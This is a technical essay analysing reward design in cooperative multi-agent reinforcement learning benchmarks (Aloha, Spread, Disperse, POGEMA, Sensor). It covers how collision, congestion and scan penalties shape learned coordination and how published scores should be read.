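Without a collision penalty, and with only one neighbour that might send, an island's sending raises the expected team reward as long as that neighbour sends less than half the time. With Aloha's rewards and penalty, the limit falls to 0.1/10.2, or just under 1%. Every island has two or three neighbours, and with three the limit is about 0.33% for each. Both of these lower limits roughly halve if the penalty is 10 per lost message rather than 10 per collision, and the published description fits either reading.

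Ordinary exploration exceeds these limits. Wang and colleagues' agents start by acting at random on every step, and the share of random steps gradually falls to 5% by step 50,000 and stays there. An island that has learned to stay silent still sends on 2.5% of steps, because half of its random actions are "send". An island that sends next to three such neighbours collides with at least one of them 7.3% of the time, so its average result is about −0.64. With two neighbours, the average is about −0.40. A learner that averages over its neighbours' behaviour, as independent Q-learning and VDN do, will therefore rate silence above sending even when all its neighbours have learned to stay silent. More training doesn't correct this as long as the exploration rate stays at 5%.

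The islands could earn much more with a fixed schedule. If the array is coloured like a chessboard, the five dark islands can send at odd steps and the five light ones at even steps. Islands of the same colour are never neighbours, so no messages collide. Messages arrive slightly faster than the schedule sends them, so the queues rarely run empty and the team earns close to 0.5 per step. No schedule can earn more, because the array has five columns of two neighbouring islands, and only one island in each column can send at each step without a collision. Each island needs only its position and a count of the steps, so the schedule works without communication. The order is a convention, since the light islands could equally well go first.

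During training, however, this schedule yields less reward than silence. At 5% exploration, each island whose turn it is to be quiet sends anyway on 2.5% of steps and collides with two or three neighbours. The array has 13 neighbouring pairs, so there are about 0.32 collisions per step. The penalties total 3.2 per step, while delivered messages earn less than 0.5. A team that prefers silence loses only about 0.06 per step at the same exploration rate. A coordination graph can avoid the problem because it stores the −10 as the value of both neighbours sending, separately from the value of one sending alone.

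A policy-gradient method can also avoid this problem, because it explores through the policy's own action probabilities, which can fall below 1%. This may explain why separate policies do learn to send in *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which tested MAPPO on Aloha. At the start, ten islands that each send half the time cause an average of 3.25 collisions and a loss of more than 32 per step. The teams soon learned to avoid collisions and reached positive returns.

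In two other versions of the method, the islands chose one after another, and each saw the queues and choices of some or all of the islands before it. Both versions earned more reward than separate choice over ten training runs. In one recorded step, every island had one message waiting. When the islands chose separately, neighbouring islands 2 and 7 both stayed silent, which made it safer for islands 3 and 6 to send. When island 7 could see that its neighbours 2 and 8 were silent, it sent as well, and the team delivered one more message.

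The comparison put the separate policies at an unnecessary disadvantage. The agents had no memory and saw only the present step, so they could not alternate by counting steps. Their best remaining simple convention was for one colour always to send, which delivers about three messages per step, the number that arrive at five islands. Sharing choices may therefore help partly by substituting for memory.

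### Reading the Aloha scores

Wang and colleagues' table of final results gives Aloha scores from 25.3 to 60.7 without naming a unit. The scores are probably counts of delivered messages, because *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* plots the return on the same task on axes that end at about 5 or 6. With a reward of 0.1 per message, a return of 6 corresponds to 60 messages.

The table compares several rules for choosing the edges of a coordination graph, each trained with three different extra loss terms. The complete graph scored 35.7, 49.9 and 50.0, and randomly chosen edges scored between 37.1 and 45.8. The best score, 60.7, came from a rule that keeps the edges where joint and separate values differ most, but the same rule scored 51.1 and 41.1 with the other two loss terms. Changing the extra loss term thus moved the result by almost 20 messages, more than the gap between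 most of the rules, so the table is weak evidence about which graph suits the task. Wang and colleagues also found that sparse graphs oscillate during training on Aloha, while random ones are the most stable.

The 13 neighbouring pairs of islands also form cycles, on which Max-Sum can choose a suboptimal joint action. *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* avoids cycles by choosing a new tree at each step. A tree that connects ten islands has nine edges, so at each step it leaves out at least four of the pairs that can collide.

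Later results on Aloha are few. Järnefelt and colleagues included it in 2024, but Gupta and colleagues left it out in 2025.

A fixed transmission schedule is not enough when some messages are worth more than others. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Pragmatic Communication and Control* (2023), several sensors with limited views help guide a robot over one shared channel, and a transmission succeeds only if exactly one sensor sends. Each sensor has to judge whether its view matters more than what the others may be seeing. The sensors' reward is the robot's reward over the following period, minus a penalty for collisions. The study's centralised case has a single sensor that sees the whole map and never collides, so a performance gap between the two cases combines the effects of collisions and partial views.

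### Spread and its variants

Many studies of collisions between moving agents start from Spread, also called cooperative navigation. Lowe and colleagues released it in 2017 as part of the particle world, a 2D simulation where disc-shaped agents accelerate, drift and push each other away on contact. The team has to cover as many landmarks as it has agents, so the agents must work out who goes where. At every step, the team's reward falls by the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent, and each agent loses 1 for every other agent it touches. Spread needs coordination even without the collision penalty, because two agents that head for the same landmark leave another uncovered. The penalty also discourages them from colliding on the way.

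The weight of the collision penalty relative to the distance loss depends on the number of agents. In the original code, each agent's reward includes the full distance loss, and the team receives the sum over all agents. With *N* agents, the team reward therefore counts each distance *N* times but each collision only twice, once for each agent involved. The agents are 0.3 wide, so two of them cannot sit on landmarks less than 0.3 apart without colliding. Avoiding the collision adds up to 0.3 to the total distance, which lowers the team reward by up to 0.3*N* per step. With three agents this is at most 0.9, less than the collision penalty of 2, so the best policy avoids the collision. With ten agents it can reach 3, and the best policy accepts a collision whenever two landmarks are less than 0.1 apart.

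*Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaces the distance loss with a reward of 4 when the agents cover every landmark. It also applies a penalty of 1 for collisions, at most once per step. This cap keeps the penalty from outweighing the reward in large teams, and the method reached 98% coverage with 100 agents. But in a crowd, the cap also leaves most collisions unpenalized. If each of 100 agents had an independent 5% chance of touching another at a given step, at least one would do so on 99.4% of steps, and further collisions on those steps would add no penalty.

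Other designers changed the size of the collision penalty relative to the reward for progress. Nayak and colleagues give an agent a reward of 5 at its goal and a penalty of 5 per collision. *Maximum Correntropy Value Decomposition for Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a version of Spread with five discrete actions. The team gains 1 when the agent closest to a landmark moves nearer and loses 1 when it moves away. Each collision carries a penalty of 10 and returns the agents to their previous positions. *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2024) uses a grid on which each agent travels to its own goal.

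| Task | Reward for progress | Charge for a collision | Reward for standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, original | minus the distances, at every step | 1 for each agent involved | the distance loss continues |
| Spread, sparse | 4 for full coverage | 1, at most once per step | 0 |
| Spread, five actions | 1 for a step nearer, −1 for a step away | 10, and the agents move back | 0 |
| Target | 5 at the goal | 5 | no goal reward |
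| Grid path-finding | 3 for finishing, −0.07 for a step nearer, −0.075 for a step away | 0.5 | −0.075 per step away from the goal |

The reward for standing still, shown in the last column, matters as much as the size of the collision penalty. Where standing still earns 0, a team that has not yet learned to avoid collisions can do best by not moving, just as Pursuit teams gave up attacking. In grid path-finding, an agent that waits away from its goal loses reward at every step. An agent ten steps from its goal can earn 2.3 by going there, and it would take five collisions to cancel that.

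### How large the charge should be

In the five-action version of Spread, the size of the collision penalty affects how agents behave. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 by stepping into a cell that another agent might also enter. If both enter, neither advances and the team receives the penalty. If the agent stays where it is, it gets 0. The table gives the average reward for stepping forward with three kinds of neighbour. The first stands still except for 5% random exploration, so it enters the cell 1% of the time. The second acts at random and enters 20% of the time. The third is crossing the agent's path and enters 75% of the time.

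| Charge | Neighbour stands still (1%) | Neighbour acts at random (20%) | Neighbour is crossing (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 0.89 | −1.20 | −7.25 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −19.20 | −74.75 |

A penalty of 0.1 is too small to teach the agent to give way. It should step forward every time, even though it will collide with a crossing neighbour in three cases out of four. With a penalty of 1, it should move unless a collision is likely. With a penalty of 10, it should stop next to a neighbour that acts at random, so a whole team can freeze early in training. The freeze need not last, because moving becomes worthwhile again once the neighbours stand still. With a penalty of 100, even the exploration left over later in training is enough to keep every agent in place. Aloha has the same ratio of penalty to reward, 100 to 1.

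Nayak and colleagues tested each trained team of ten agents for 100 episodes on the Target task. Teams trained with DGN+ATOC, an earlier method in which agents exchange information over a graph, had only 1.97 collisions per episode, but the ten agents never all reached their goals in the same episode. Teams trained with Nayak and colleagues' own method, InforMARL, had 4.73 collisions per episode and succeeded every time. The researchers explain that some of the weaker policies hardly move the agents from their starting positions, so collision counts mean little without success rates. An overly large collision penalty is unlikely to be the reason here, because the DGN+ATOC teams had an average return of −201, against 429 for InforMARL. Standing still was therefore a failure to learn, not a good response to the rewards.

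InforMARL's agents had little reason to avoid every collision. A return of 429 is about 43 per agent, which is only possible if agents receive the reward of 5 at every step they spend at their goals. A collision therefore reduces an agent's return by about as much as arriving one step late. When Nayak and colleagues tested a policy trained with three agents on teams of up to fifteen, collisions per agent rose from 0.40 with three agents to 1.28 with fifteen, while the success rate stayed at 99% or above. They suggest a stricter penalty to reduce collisions.

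### Who pays, and what happens after a collision

In a task with one shared reward, every collision penalizes every agent. A team of ten has 45 pairs, and each agent belongs to nine of them. If all pairs collide equally often, 80% of the penalties an agent receives come from collisions it had no part in, compared with a third in a team of three. An independent learner cannot tell these penalties apart from its own, so the signal it needs to learn to avoid collisions gets weaker as the team grows. A central critic that sees everyone's position can make up for some of this.

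Penalising only the agents that collided makes the signal clearer, but the agents then no longer share one reward, so the task is no longer a Dec-POMDP. An agent that stops in a doorway is not penalised even if it makes three others wait. *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* attributes the poor performance of independent Q-learning in path-finding to agents maximising their own rewards, which makes them aggressive and slows down the team. The paper changes the reward so that agents also gain from cooperating. The version of Spread in the PettingZoo software library combines shared and individual rewards. By default, half of an agent's reward comes from the team's distance loss and half from its own collisions.

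An environment can also block a collision instead of penalizing it. If two agents try to enter the same cell and both stay where they are, each loses one step. On the path-finding grid above, a lost step reduces the reward by 0.075, about a seventh of the collision penalty, so blocking alone might not stop agents from colliding often. Blocking deters collisions better in narrow passages, where two agents facing each other can stay stuck for the rest of the episode. The five-action version of Spread both moves colliding agents back and penalizes them by 10.

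If a collision ends the episode, the team loses whatever reward it would still have earned. When rewards are negative, the team can therefore gain by colliding. In the original Spread, a team that loses 3 per step and has 20 steps left would avoid a loss of 60 by colliding, for a penalty of 2. Ending the episode also cuts off early experience. In Aloha, ten islands that send at random avoid a collision in fewer than one step in ten. If the first collision ended the episode, most early episodes would last a single step, and the islands could hardly learn to alternate.

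CAMAR (2025), a benchmark for path-finding with continuous movement, includes classical planners such as RRT*, which search for a path without learning. Designers can compare a trained team with these planners to check whether the collision penalty is too high. If the planners bring most agents to their goals while the trained team has few collisions but also few arrivals, the agents have probably learned to stand still.

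## Congestion and staffing quotas

A collision is a clash between particular agents at one moment. In other tasks, the reward depends on how many agents use a place, regardless of which ones. Congestion is a loss that grows as the number of agents sharing a resource exceeds its capacity, as on a road that slows down when it fills. With a staffing quota, the team loses reward when too few agents come.

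### Rewards that depend on a head count

One formula covers all three cases. Let *n* with index *j* be the number of agents that choose resource *j*, which may be a radio channel, a road or a hospital. The team's reward is

$$R(a) = \sum_j f_j(n_j)$$

where each function *f* gives the value of one resource at every possible load. Its shape determines how the agents should divide themselves.

| | Value of a resource with *n* users | Best number of users |
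|---|---|---|
| Collision | *r* for one user, −*p* for two or more | 1 |
| Congestion | *n* e^(−*n*/*c*), for a capacity of *c* | *c* |
| Quota | min(*n* − *x*, 0), for a need of *x* | *x* or more |

MACO's Hallway has the same kind of reward, but for groups instead of agents. The team earns 1 when a single group reaches the goal and loses 0.5*n* when *n* groups move there together.

The formula goes back to congestion games, which the economist Robert Rosenthal defined in 1973. Each player chooses one or more resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and receives a penalty for each that depends only on how many players use it. Rosenthal proved that every such game has at least one stable outcome, in which no player can lower its own penalty by switching alone. For each resource, he added up the penalty with one user, with two users, and so on up to the actual number, then summed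 the results over all resources. Whenever a player lowers its own penalty by switching, this sum falls by the same amount, so a series of selfish improvements has to end.

A stable outcome can still be poor for the group, as a variant of the bar problem shows. In the economist Brian Arthur's original version, published in 1994, each of 100 people decides separately whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than 60 come. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer later turned it into a team task with several nights, each worth *n* e^(−*n*/*c*) to the team when *n* agents attend and the capacity is *c*. With twelve agents, four nights and a capacity of one, if each agent cares only about its own evening, three attend each night and the team's total is 0.60. The team does best, with a total of 1.10, when nine agents attend one night and one attends each of the others. Any of the nine would have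 a better evening on one of the quiet nights, so Rosenthal's players would move. Agents that share one reward have a reason to stay, because moving would lower the team's total by about 0.10.

### Why identical agents crowd together

Most cooperative methods train one neural network and give every agent a copy. According to *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about a popular software library, the original library shares all parameters among the agents, and the extended version adds an option to train separate networks. Sharing speeds up learning because every agent's experience improves the same network. But a trained agent usually picks the action with the highest value, and copies of a network compute the same values from the same input. If twelve such agents all receive the same report that hospital 2 needs six people, either all of them go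 or none do.

Suppose a task needs exactly 6 of 12 agents, and the team loses 1 point for each agent above or below that number. If the agents are identical and always pick their best action, they all go or all stay, and the team loses 6 points either way. If each agent goes with probability one half, exactly 6 arrive 23% of the time, and the average loss is 1.35 points. If the agents are numbered and agents 1 to 6 go, the team loses nothing. This rule is a convention, since sending agents 7 to 12 would work just as well.

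Designers can break the tie by adding each agent's number to its input or by training separate networks. Differences in the agents' positions and memories can also break it. Messages help only if the agents already differ in some way. In a complete coordination graph with shared networks and identical inputs, all agents send one another the same Max-Sum messages and make the same choice. In a star-shaped graph, where one central agent has an edge to each of the others, the central agent can choose differently, but the outer agents still act alike.

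### One step of Disperse

In Disperse, twelve agents each choose one of four hospitals at every step. Only one randomly selected hospital needs staff at the next step. If too few agents go there, the whole team loses 1 for each missing agent. An agent observes only its current hospital, including that hospital's need for the next step.

Suppose three agents are at each of four hospitals and hospital 2 will need six. The three agents at hospital 2 see the need and stay. Each of the other nine sees a need of zero and can infer only that one of the other three hospitals has the need. The penalty depends on what these nine do.

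| What the nine uninformed agents do | Agents at hospital 2 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stay where they are | 3 | 3 |
| Each move to another hospital at random | 6 on average | 0.55 on average |
| Each move to the next hospital in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Learn about the need from a message and go there | 12 | 0 |

The rule of moving to the next hospital needs no messages, and identical agents can follow it because their different positions break the tie. It would work equally well if the need were at any other hospital, but it is sure to meet the full need only once. After this step, six agents are at hospital 2, three each at hospitals 1 and 4, and none at hospital 3, so a need of six at hospital 4 would go half unmet. Agents that meet at a hospital see the same thing from then on and never separate, so eventually all twelve travel together. If every need is six, this team loses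 nothing when the need arises at its current hospital or the next one, and 6 otherwise. It loses 3 per step on average, the same as a team that never moves. Agents that remember where they came from, or that know their own number, could split up again.

Messages solve the immediate problem, but if all twelve agents go to hospital 2, nobody will see the next need when it arises elsewhere, which happens three times out of four. If that need is again six, the team can do no better than spread over the other three hospitals and lose 2 on average. It can avoid this loss by keeping two agents as scouts, each alone at a different hospital. When neither the scouts nor the main group sees a need, it must be at the fourth hospital, and ten agents can go there. A team that communicates can therefore avoid every penalty as long as no need exceeds ten. Dispersing helps such a team mainly because it lets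 the agents see more.

### Does overstaffing cost anything?

Published descriptions of Disperse differ on whether overstaffing is penalised. Wang and colleagues penalise only a shortfall. Gupta and colleagues at one point mention penalties for both under- and overstaffing, but their reward formula is min(*y* − *x*, 0), where *y* agents came and *x* were needed. This equals zero whenever enough agents come, which agrees with the 2021 rules. Scores from either paper are best read as scores on a task with no penalty for surplus agents.

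The two rules test different abilities. When only a shortfall is penalised, an agent never lowers the reward by going to a hospital that needs staff. Even early in training, when the other eleven agents choose hospitals at random, an agent that goes to a hospital needing six reduces the shortfall 97% of the time. The average reward therefore guides an independent learner towards the right action, and relative overgeneralisation doesn't arise. The remaining difficulty is finding out where staff are needed.

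If each surplus agent also lowers the team's reward by 1, going still raises it by 0.93 on average while the others act at random. Once the other eleven have learned to go, a twelfth agent lowers it by 1. Independent learners can then all go to the hospital, learn that going is bad, and all stay away. This version tests whether the agents can break ties, and it would remain hard even if every agent saw every need. It also has to exempt hospitals that need nobody, because with a total need of six, six of the twelve agents are always surplus somewhere, and the team could not avoid a penalty that applied at every hospital.

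### Reading the Disperse scores

Under either rule the reward is never above zero, so a team's return cannot be positive. Yet Wang and colleagues report final scores between 7.71 and 9.45, without explaining how a penalty could produce positive scores. Gupta and colleagues report negative returns, consistent with the formula, and their best is −0.4.

One possible explanation is that the 2021 code adds a constant to the reward, but this is a guess, since neither paper mentions one. If the constant came to 10 per episode, the best score of 9.45 would correspond to a return of −0.55, close to the best later result. A constant would not change the ranking of the methods, but it would change how large the gaps between them look. The score of 9.45 is 17% higher than the 8.07 scored with one complete coordination graph. With the constant removed, the shortfalls would be 0.55 and 1.93 staff, so the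 weaker team would leave three and a half times as many places unfilled.

An attention-based graph scored 9.45. It learns how relevant each agent's observations are to every other agent and keeps the edges with the highest relevance. The sparse graphs that select edges by action values scored between 8.28 and 8.74, and the complete graph between 8.02 and 8.14. The attention-based graph was also the most stable during training on Disperse, but it had the lowest final score of all the graphs on Aloha, Hallway and Gather.

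Another attention-based method, Li and colleagues' implicit coordination graph, did best on Disperse in Gupta and colleagues' 2025 experiments, though its agents caught nothing in Pursuit. Together with the reward rule, these results suggest that Disperse mostly tests whether the agents that see the need can tell the others about it.

Results from Gather complicate this reading. There, too, only some agents know the best place, but teams using the attention-based graph of 2021 won only about half their episodes, while teams using most other graphs won nearly all of theirs. Gather penalises a team that splits up, so the agents also have to commit to a shared choice. In Disperse, an agent that hears of a need can act on it alone, which may be why attention is sufficient there.

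*Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* supports the same reading less directly, reporting that a star-shaped graph did much better on Disperse than the complete graph. In a star, an agent that sees the need could send the centre a message favouring the needy hospital. The centre would choose that hospital, and the other agents would follow because their pairwise values reward being where the centre is. This strategy suits Disperse because the task does not penalise surplus agents, although it leaves no agents scouting the other hospitals.

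The star may also have succeeded because it has no cycles, so Max-Sum makes no errors on it. To measure how much such errors reduce returns on a complete graph, the researchers built a one-step quota game. Agents belong to groups of three, and choosing action B carries a penalty of 0.5. If all three members of a group choose B, the team receives 2.5. With fifteen or more agents, the complete graph earned little because Max-Sum often chose the wrong actions, while the paper's own tree-based method kept earning the maximum. The complete graph's returns fell only above twelve agents, the number in Disperse, so these errors probably don't explain the whole difference. But agents in the quota game have two actions instead of four, which makes it easier for Max-Sum to choose correctly.

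*Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization* (2026) models real hospitals, representing departments as queues and letting each department's controller speed up its work by at most 15%. In a simple queue with one server, the average number of patients present is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of time the server is busy. That is one patient at 50%, four at 80% and nineteen at 95%, so a little extra capacity reduces crowding far more in a busy department. Cooperative controllers relieved congestion both when they always took their best action and when they chose partly at random, while independent learners were less stable. Because the cooperative controllers both saw what their neighbours were doing and received part of their neighbours' reward, the comparison can't separate the effect of the information from that of the reward.

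### Crowded corridors in POGEMA

In Disperse an agent can reach any hospital in one step, and only the reward function determines the penalty for crowding. When agents have to travel through shared corridors, crowding slows them down. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2025) provides a grid for studying this, along with maps, measures and twelve existing methods to compare. Each agent sees the obstacles and other agents within a set distance, and the direction of its goal. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. For methods that need a shared reward, the team's reward is the fraction of agents that reach a goal at that step.

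The grid blocks collisions instead of penalising them, so agents that try to enter the same cell at once all stay where they are. An optional setting lets one agent in and holds the others back. This makes the task easier because the agents don't have to break the tie themselves, so scores are comparable only between runs that use the same setting.

Designers also choose what happens when an agent reaches its goal. In one variant the agent stays there, so an agent that arrives early can block a corridor for the rest. In another it disappears, and the map empties as the episode goes on. In the lifelong variant, each agent receives a new goal as soon as it reaches its current one, so the number of agents on the map stays constant. Designers measure performance in the lifelong variant by throughput, the number of goals reached per step. In the one-goal variants, they use the sum of the steps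 that all agents take to arrive.

Skrynnik and colleagues derive six scores from these measures and from counts of collisions and computing time.

| Score | What it measures | Maps |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | steps or throughput, relative to the best method | similar to those in training |
| Out-of-distribution | the same | tiles cut from city maps |
| Cooperation | the same | small hand-made puzzles |
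| Coordination | 1 minus collisions per agent and step | mazes and random obstacles |
| Scalability | growth of computing time with the number of agents | a large warehouse |
| Pathfinding | path length of one agent alone, against the shortest path | large city maps |

Two of the scores measure less than their names suggest. Scalability measures only computing time, so a method can score well while its agents are stuck in a jam. Coordination is based on collisions, so a team that never moves gets a perfect score. It also stays close to 1 in most cases. For example, 64 agents that collide 800 times in 256 steps still score 0.95. The scores that compare steps or throughput are better measures of crowding, because waiting and detours lower them directly.

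Central planners, which see the whole map and plan for every agent, scored highest on performance, cooperation and unfamiliar maps. When each agent had one goal, the planner LaCAM was far ahead. SCRIMP and DCC, two path-finding methods that combine learning with search and let agents communicate, came next. The value decomposition methods VDN, QMIX and the more flexible QPLEX did much worse. MAMBA, whose agents communicate and learn a model of their environment, was the best general learning method, but it solved none of the unfamiliar maps.

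In the lifelong variant, the planner RHCR did best on every measure except computing time, but the general learning methods did about as well as some of the hybrids. Skrynnik and colleagues attribute this partly to the observations, which they took from Follower, a method designed for lifelong path-finding. The scoring may also contribute. With one goal per agent, a method scores 0 on a map unless every agent arrives. If each of 32 agents had an independent 98% chance of arriving, the team would succeed 52% of the time, and with 64 agents only 27%. In the lifelong variant, one stuck agent reduces throughput only by that agent's share. The same mistakes therefore lower the score much more in the one-goal variant, especially for larger teams.

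The planners' lead partly reflects their complete information, so a decentralised team might be unable to match them however well it learns.

Congestion depends on the size and layout of the map as well as the number of agents. On a city map of 256 by 256 cells, 100 agents occupy 0.15% of the cells and rarely meet. Skrynnik and colleagues therefore cut each city map into sixteen tiles of 64 by 64 cells, where 100 agents occupy 2.4%. Their mazes have corridors one cell wide, where two agents that meet head-on cannot pass each other. The warehouse maps have no such bottlenecks, but many agents can still reduce throughput there, especially if they are unevenly spread.

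Higher agent density hinders movement much more in a narrow corridor than in the open, where an agent can usually step aside. For a rough calculation, suppose agents fill a share *d* of the corridor's cells and half of them travel each way. The chance that a stretch of ten cells holds no oncoming agent is (1 − *d*/2)^10, which is 90% at a density of 2%, 60% at 10%, and 35% at 20%.

Adding agents eventually stops increasing throughput, even when they all travel in the same direction. If an agent can advance only when the next cell is empty, and the agents are randomly spread, the average number of moves per cell at each step is *d*(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of cells that are occupied. This number rises until half the cells are full and then falls. Throughput relative to the best method can hide the decline, because crowding slows the best method too. Designers who vary the number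 of agents should therefore also report absolute throughput and the density at which the best method's throughput starts to fall.

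## Sensor coverage with a cost for every scan

In Disperse, a surplus agent doesn't reduce the team's reward, so going wherever staff are needed is always safe. Coverage tasks, in which sensors watch for targets, often penalize the team for every scan, so an unnecessary scan lowers the return. Without the penalty, sensors could scan at every step, and the return would not show how many of their scans were useless. The penalty also makes inactivity attractive, because a team that never scans earns exactly 0, while a team that scans at random usually loses reward. The size of the penalty therefore affects both how much the team gains from coordinating and how easily the learners settle on never scanning.

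### Three sensors and one bit

*Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) includes a task with three sensors that is small enough to solve by hand. The sensors form a chain, with area 1 between sensors 1 and 2 and area 2 between sensors 2 and 3. A target appears in area 1 at every step, and locating it gives the team a reward of 20. Another appears in area 2 on half of the steps, and locating it gives a reward of 30. To locate a target, both neighbouring sensors have to scan its area at the same step. At each step, a sensor either scans in one of four directions, with a penalty of 5, or does nothing.

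Each sensor detects targets only in the areas next to it, so sensors 2 and 3 can detect the second target when it appears, but sensor 1 can't. Sensor 2 can scan only one area at a time, so when it scans area 2, a scan by sensor 1 is wasted. The table shows what the team earns per step if sensors 2 and 3 respond as well as possible.

| Sensor 1 | Second target present | Second target absent | Average |
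|---|---|---|---|
| scans only when the second target is absent | 30 − 10 = 20 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 15 |
| always scans | 30 − 15 = 15 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 12.5 |
| never scans | 30 − 10 = 20 | 0 | 10 |

The best possible average is 15, but it requires sensor 1 to know about area 2. QMIX averaged 12.5 with a policy in which sensor 1 scans at every step. The paper calls this policy suboptimal, which is true only in comparison with teams that can communicate. If the second target appears independently at each step, sensor 1 never learns anything that would help it choose whether to scan, so no team without messages can average more than 12.5.

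A single bit from sensor 3 to sensor 1, indicating whether the second target is there, is therefore worth 2.5 per step, because it saves the charge of 5 for a wasted scan on half of the steps. Repeating the calculation with other charges shows how the bit's value depends on the charge the designer chooses.

| Charge per scan | Best average with the bit | Best average without it | Value of the bit |
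|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 6.67 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If scans are free, sensor 1 can scan at every step and the message has no value. The message is most valuable at a charge of 6.67 per scan. Above that, without the message, sensor 1 does better by never scanning, and the team misses the first target on steps when the second is absent. At a charge of 10, the charge for two scans equals the reward for the first target, so sensor 1 has no reason to scan even with the message.

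The scan penalty also affects learning. Scanning a target worth 20 breaks even if the partner joins a quarter of the time, but a partner choosing at random among five actions joins only a fifth of the time. With such a partner, scanning area 1 loses 1 on average, while scanning a visible target in area 2 gains 1. Early experience therefore slightly discourages sensors 1 and 2 from scanning the first target. QMIX overcame this, since it reached the highest score available to it.

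The paper's own method, NDQ, adds learned messages to QMIX. One term in its training objective favours messages that make the receiver's choice of action more certain. Another, weighted by β, penalises the amount of information in the messages. At test time the agents drop the bits that training has pushed close to zero. With β at 0.001, sensor 3 learned to send one bit to sensor 1, and the other sensors learned to send nothing. The team still performed optimally when the researchers cut 80% of the messages, which is plausible because only one of the six sender–receiver pairs has useful information to share. With β at 0.00001, sensors 2 and 3 both reported to sensor 1, although one report is enough. With β at 1, the agents dropped every bit, which leaves a team with at most 12.5.

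### Fifteen sensors and three moving targets

MACO's Sensor task is much larger. Fifteen sensors stand in a 3 by 5 array while three targets move around. At each step, a sensor can scan one of the eight points around it, at a cost of 1, or do nothing. The team earns 3 if two sensors scan the same target, 4.5 if three do, and 6 if four do. Each sensor observes the identity and position of nearby targets.

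Take a sensor with one possible partner, who scans the same target with probability *q*. Joining pays when

$$3q - 1 > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

A partner that chooses at random among nine actions scans the target with probability 1/9, so joining loses 2/3 on average.

But a target may have more than two sensors within reach, which raises the chance that at least one of them joins. If the targets move over the same 15 points as the sensors, a corner has three sensors around it, any other edge point has five, and an interior point has eight. The table gives the average change in the team's reward when one more sensor joins, for different numbers of possible partners.

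| Possible partners | Average gain from joining if they act at random | Probability per partner at which joining breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.67 | 33% |
| 2 (corner) | −0.39 | 20% |
| 4 (edge) | 0.03 | 11% |
| 7 (interior) | 0.42 | 6% |

On this layout, random exploration discourages scanning only at the corners and encourages it in the interior. The danger is greater later, if the sensors learn to do nothing before they learn to scan together. With 5% random actions, each partner then scans a particular target on about 0.6% of steps. This is far below every threshold in the table, so the team is unlikely to recover.

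The MACO paper is inconsistent about how many sensors are needed for a reward. Its main text requires more than two, but its appendix lists a reward of 3 for two sensors. If the minimum is three, a sensor with two possible partners needs both of them to join. Its break-even point is then a 47% chance of each partner joining, compared with 20% under the appendix's rule, and its average loss with random partners grows from 0.39 to 0.94. The appendix is probably the better guide because it lists the rewards for two, three and four sensors, but anyone reimplementing the task should check the code.

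Under the appendix's rules, each sensor that scans a target together with others earns the team 1.5 and incurs a charge of 1, so it adds 0.5 to the team's reward however many others are scanning that target. A sensor that scans alone, or scans an empty point, loses the team 1. Once two sensors are scanning a target, every idle sensor within reach should therefore join them. The task never penalizes crowding, unlike the three-sensor task, where a third scan is always wasted. A designer who wanted sensors to agree on who stays out could give a fixed reward of 3 for any group of two or more.

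The sensors could partly coordinate without messages, for example by always scanning the visible target with the lowest number. This rule fails when neighbours see different targets. If one sensor sees targets 1 and 2 and its neighbour sees only target 2, the first would scan target 1 and the neighbour would scan target 2 alone. Wang and colleagues recorded a similar case in a team that could exchange messages. Agent 8's individual value favoured target 1, but after exchanging messages it switched to target 2, the best choice for the team.

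### Sparse graphs against the complete graph

Wang and colleagues compared the same rules for choosing a coordination graph's edges on Sensor as on Aloha. They also used the same three extra loss terms, which push the pairwise values to be small or to vary little. The table gives the lowest and highest final scores, each averaged over eight runs.

| Edges | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
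| all pairs | 0.0 | 7.38 |
| a random selection | 7.39 | 15.0 |
| pairs chosen from the learned values, by three rules | 24.0 | 26.5 |
| pairs chosen by attention to observations (one version) | 7.42 | 7.42 |

The complete graph scored exactly 0.0 with two of the three loss terms, the same score as a team that never scans. Its average score over training was also 0.00 in both cases. The learning curves cannot have been completely flat, because the paper's measure of instability is above zero for both, but the teams evidently found no lasting way to earn reward. Most likely, they learned not to scan because each scan carries a charge.

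The other five low scores look like mixtures of runs that learned to scan and runs that did not, though the paper does not list the eight runs separately. Four of these scores lie between 7.38 and 7.51, and the fifth is 15.0, about twice as much. By contrast, all nine combinations of a value-based rule and a loss term scored within 2.5 points of each other. The advantage of sparse graphs is therefore much better established here than on Aloha, where the loss term often mattered more than the choice of edges.

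The attention-based graph scored poorly here, although it did best on Disperse, where the main problem is finding out where help is needed. In Sensor, neighbouring agents often already see the same target, and the difficulty is getting two of them to scan it at once.

### Why more connections did worse

A fully connected coordination graph can represent anything a sparser one can, so its failure needs an explanation. To look for one, the researchers took two trained teams, one trained with their own sparse method and one with an ordinary, fully connected deep coordination graph. Without further training, they varied how many edges each team used to choose actions. The paper describes removing the edges with the most variable payoffs first, but its interpretation of the results makes sense only if those edges were kept longest.

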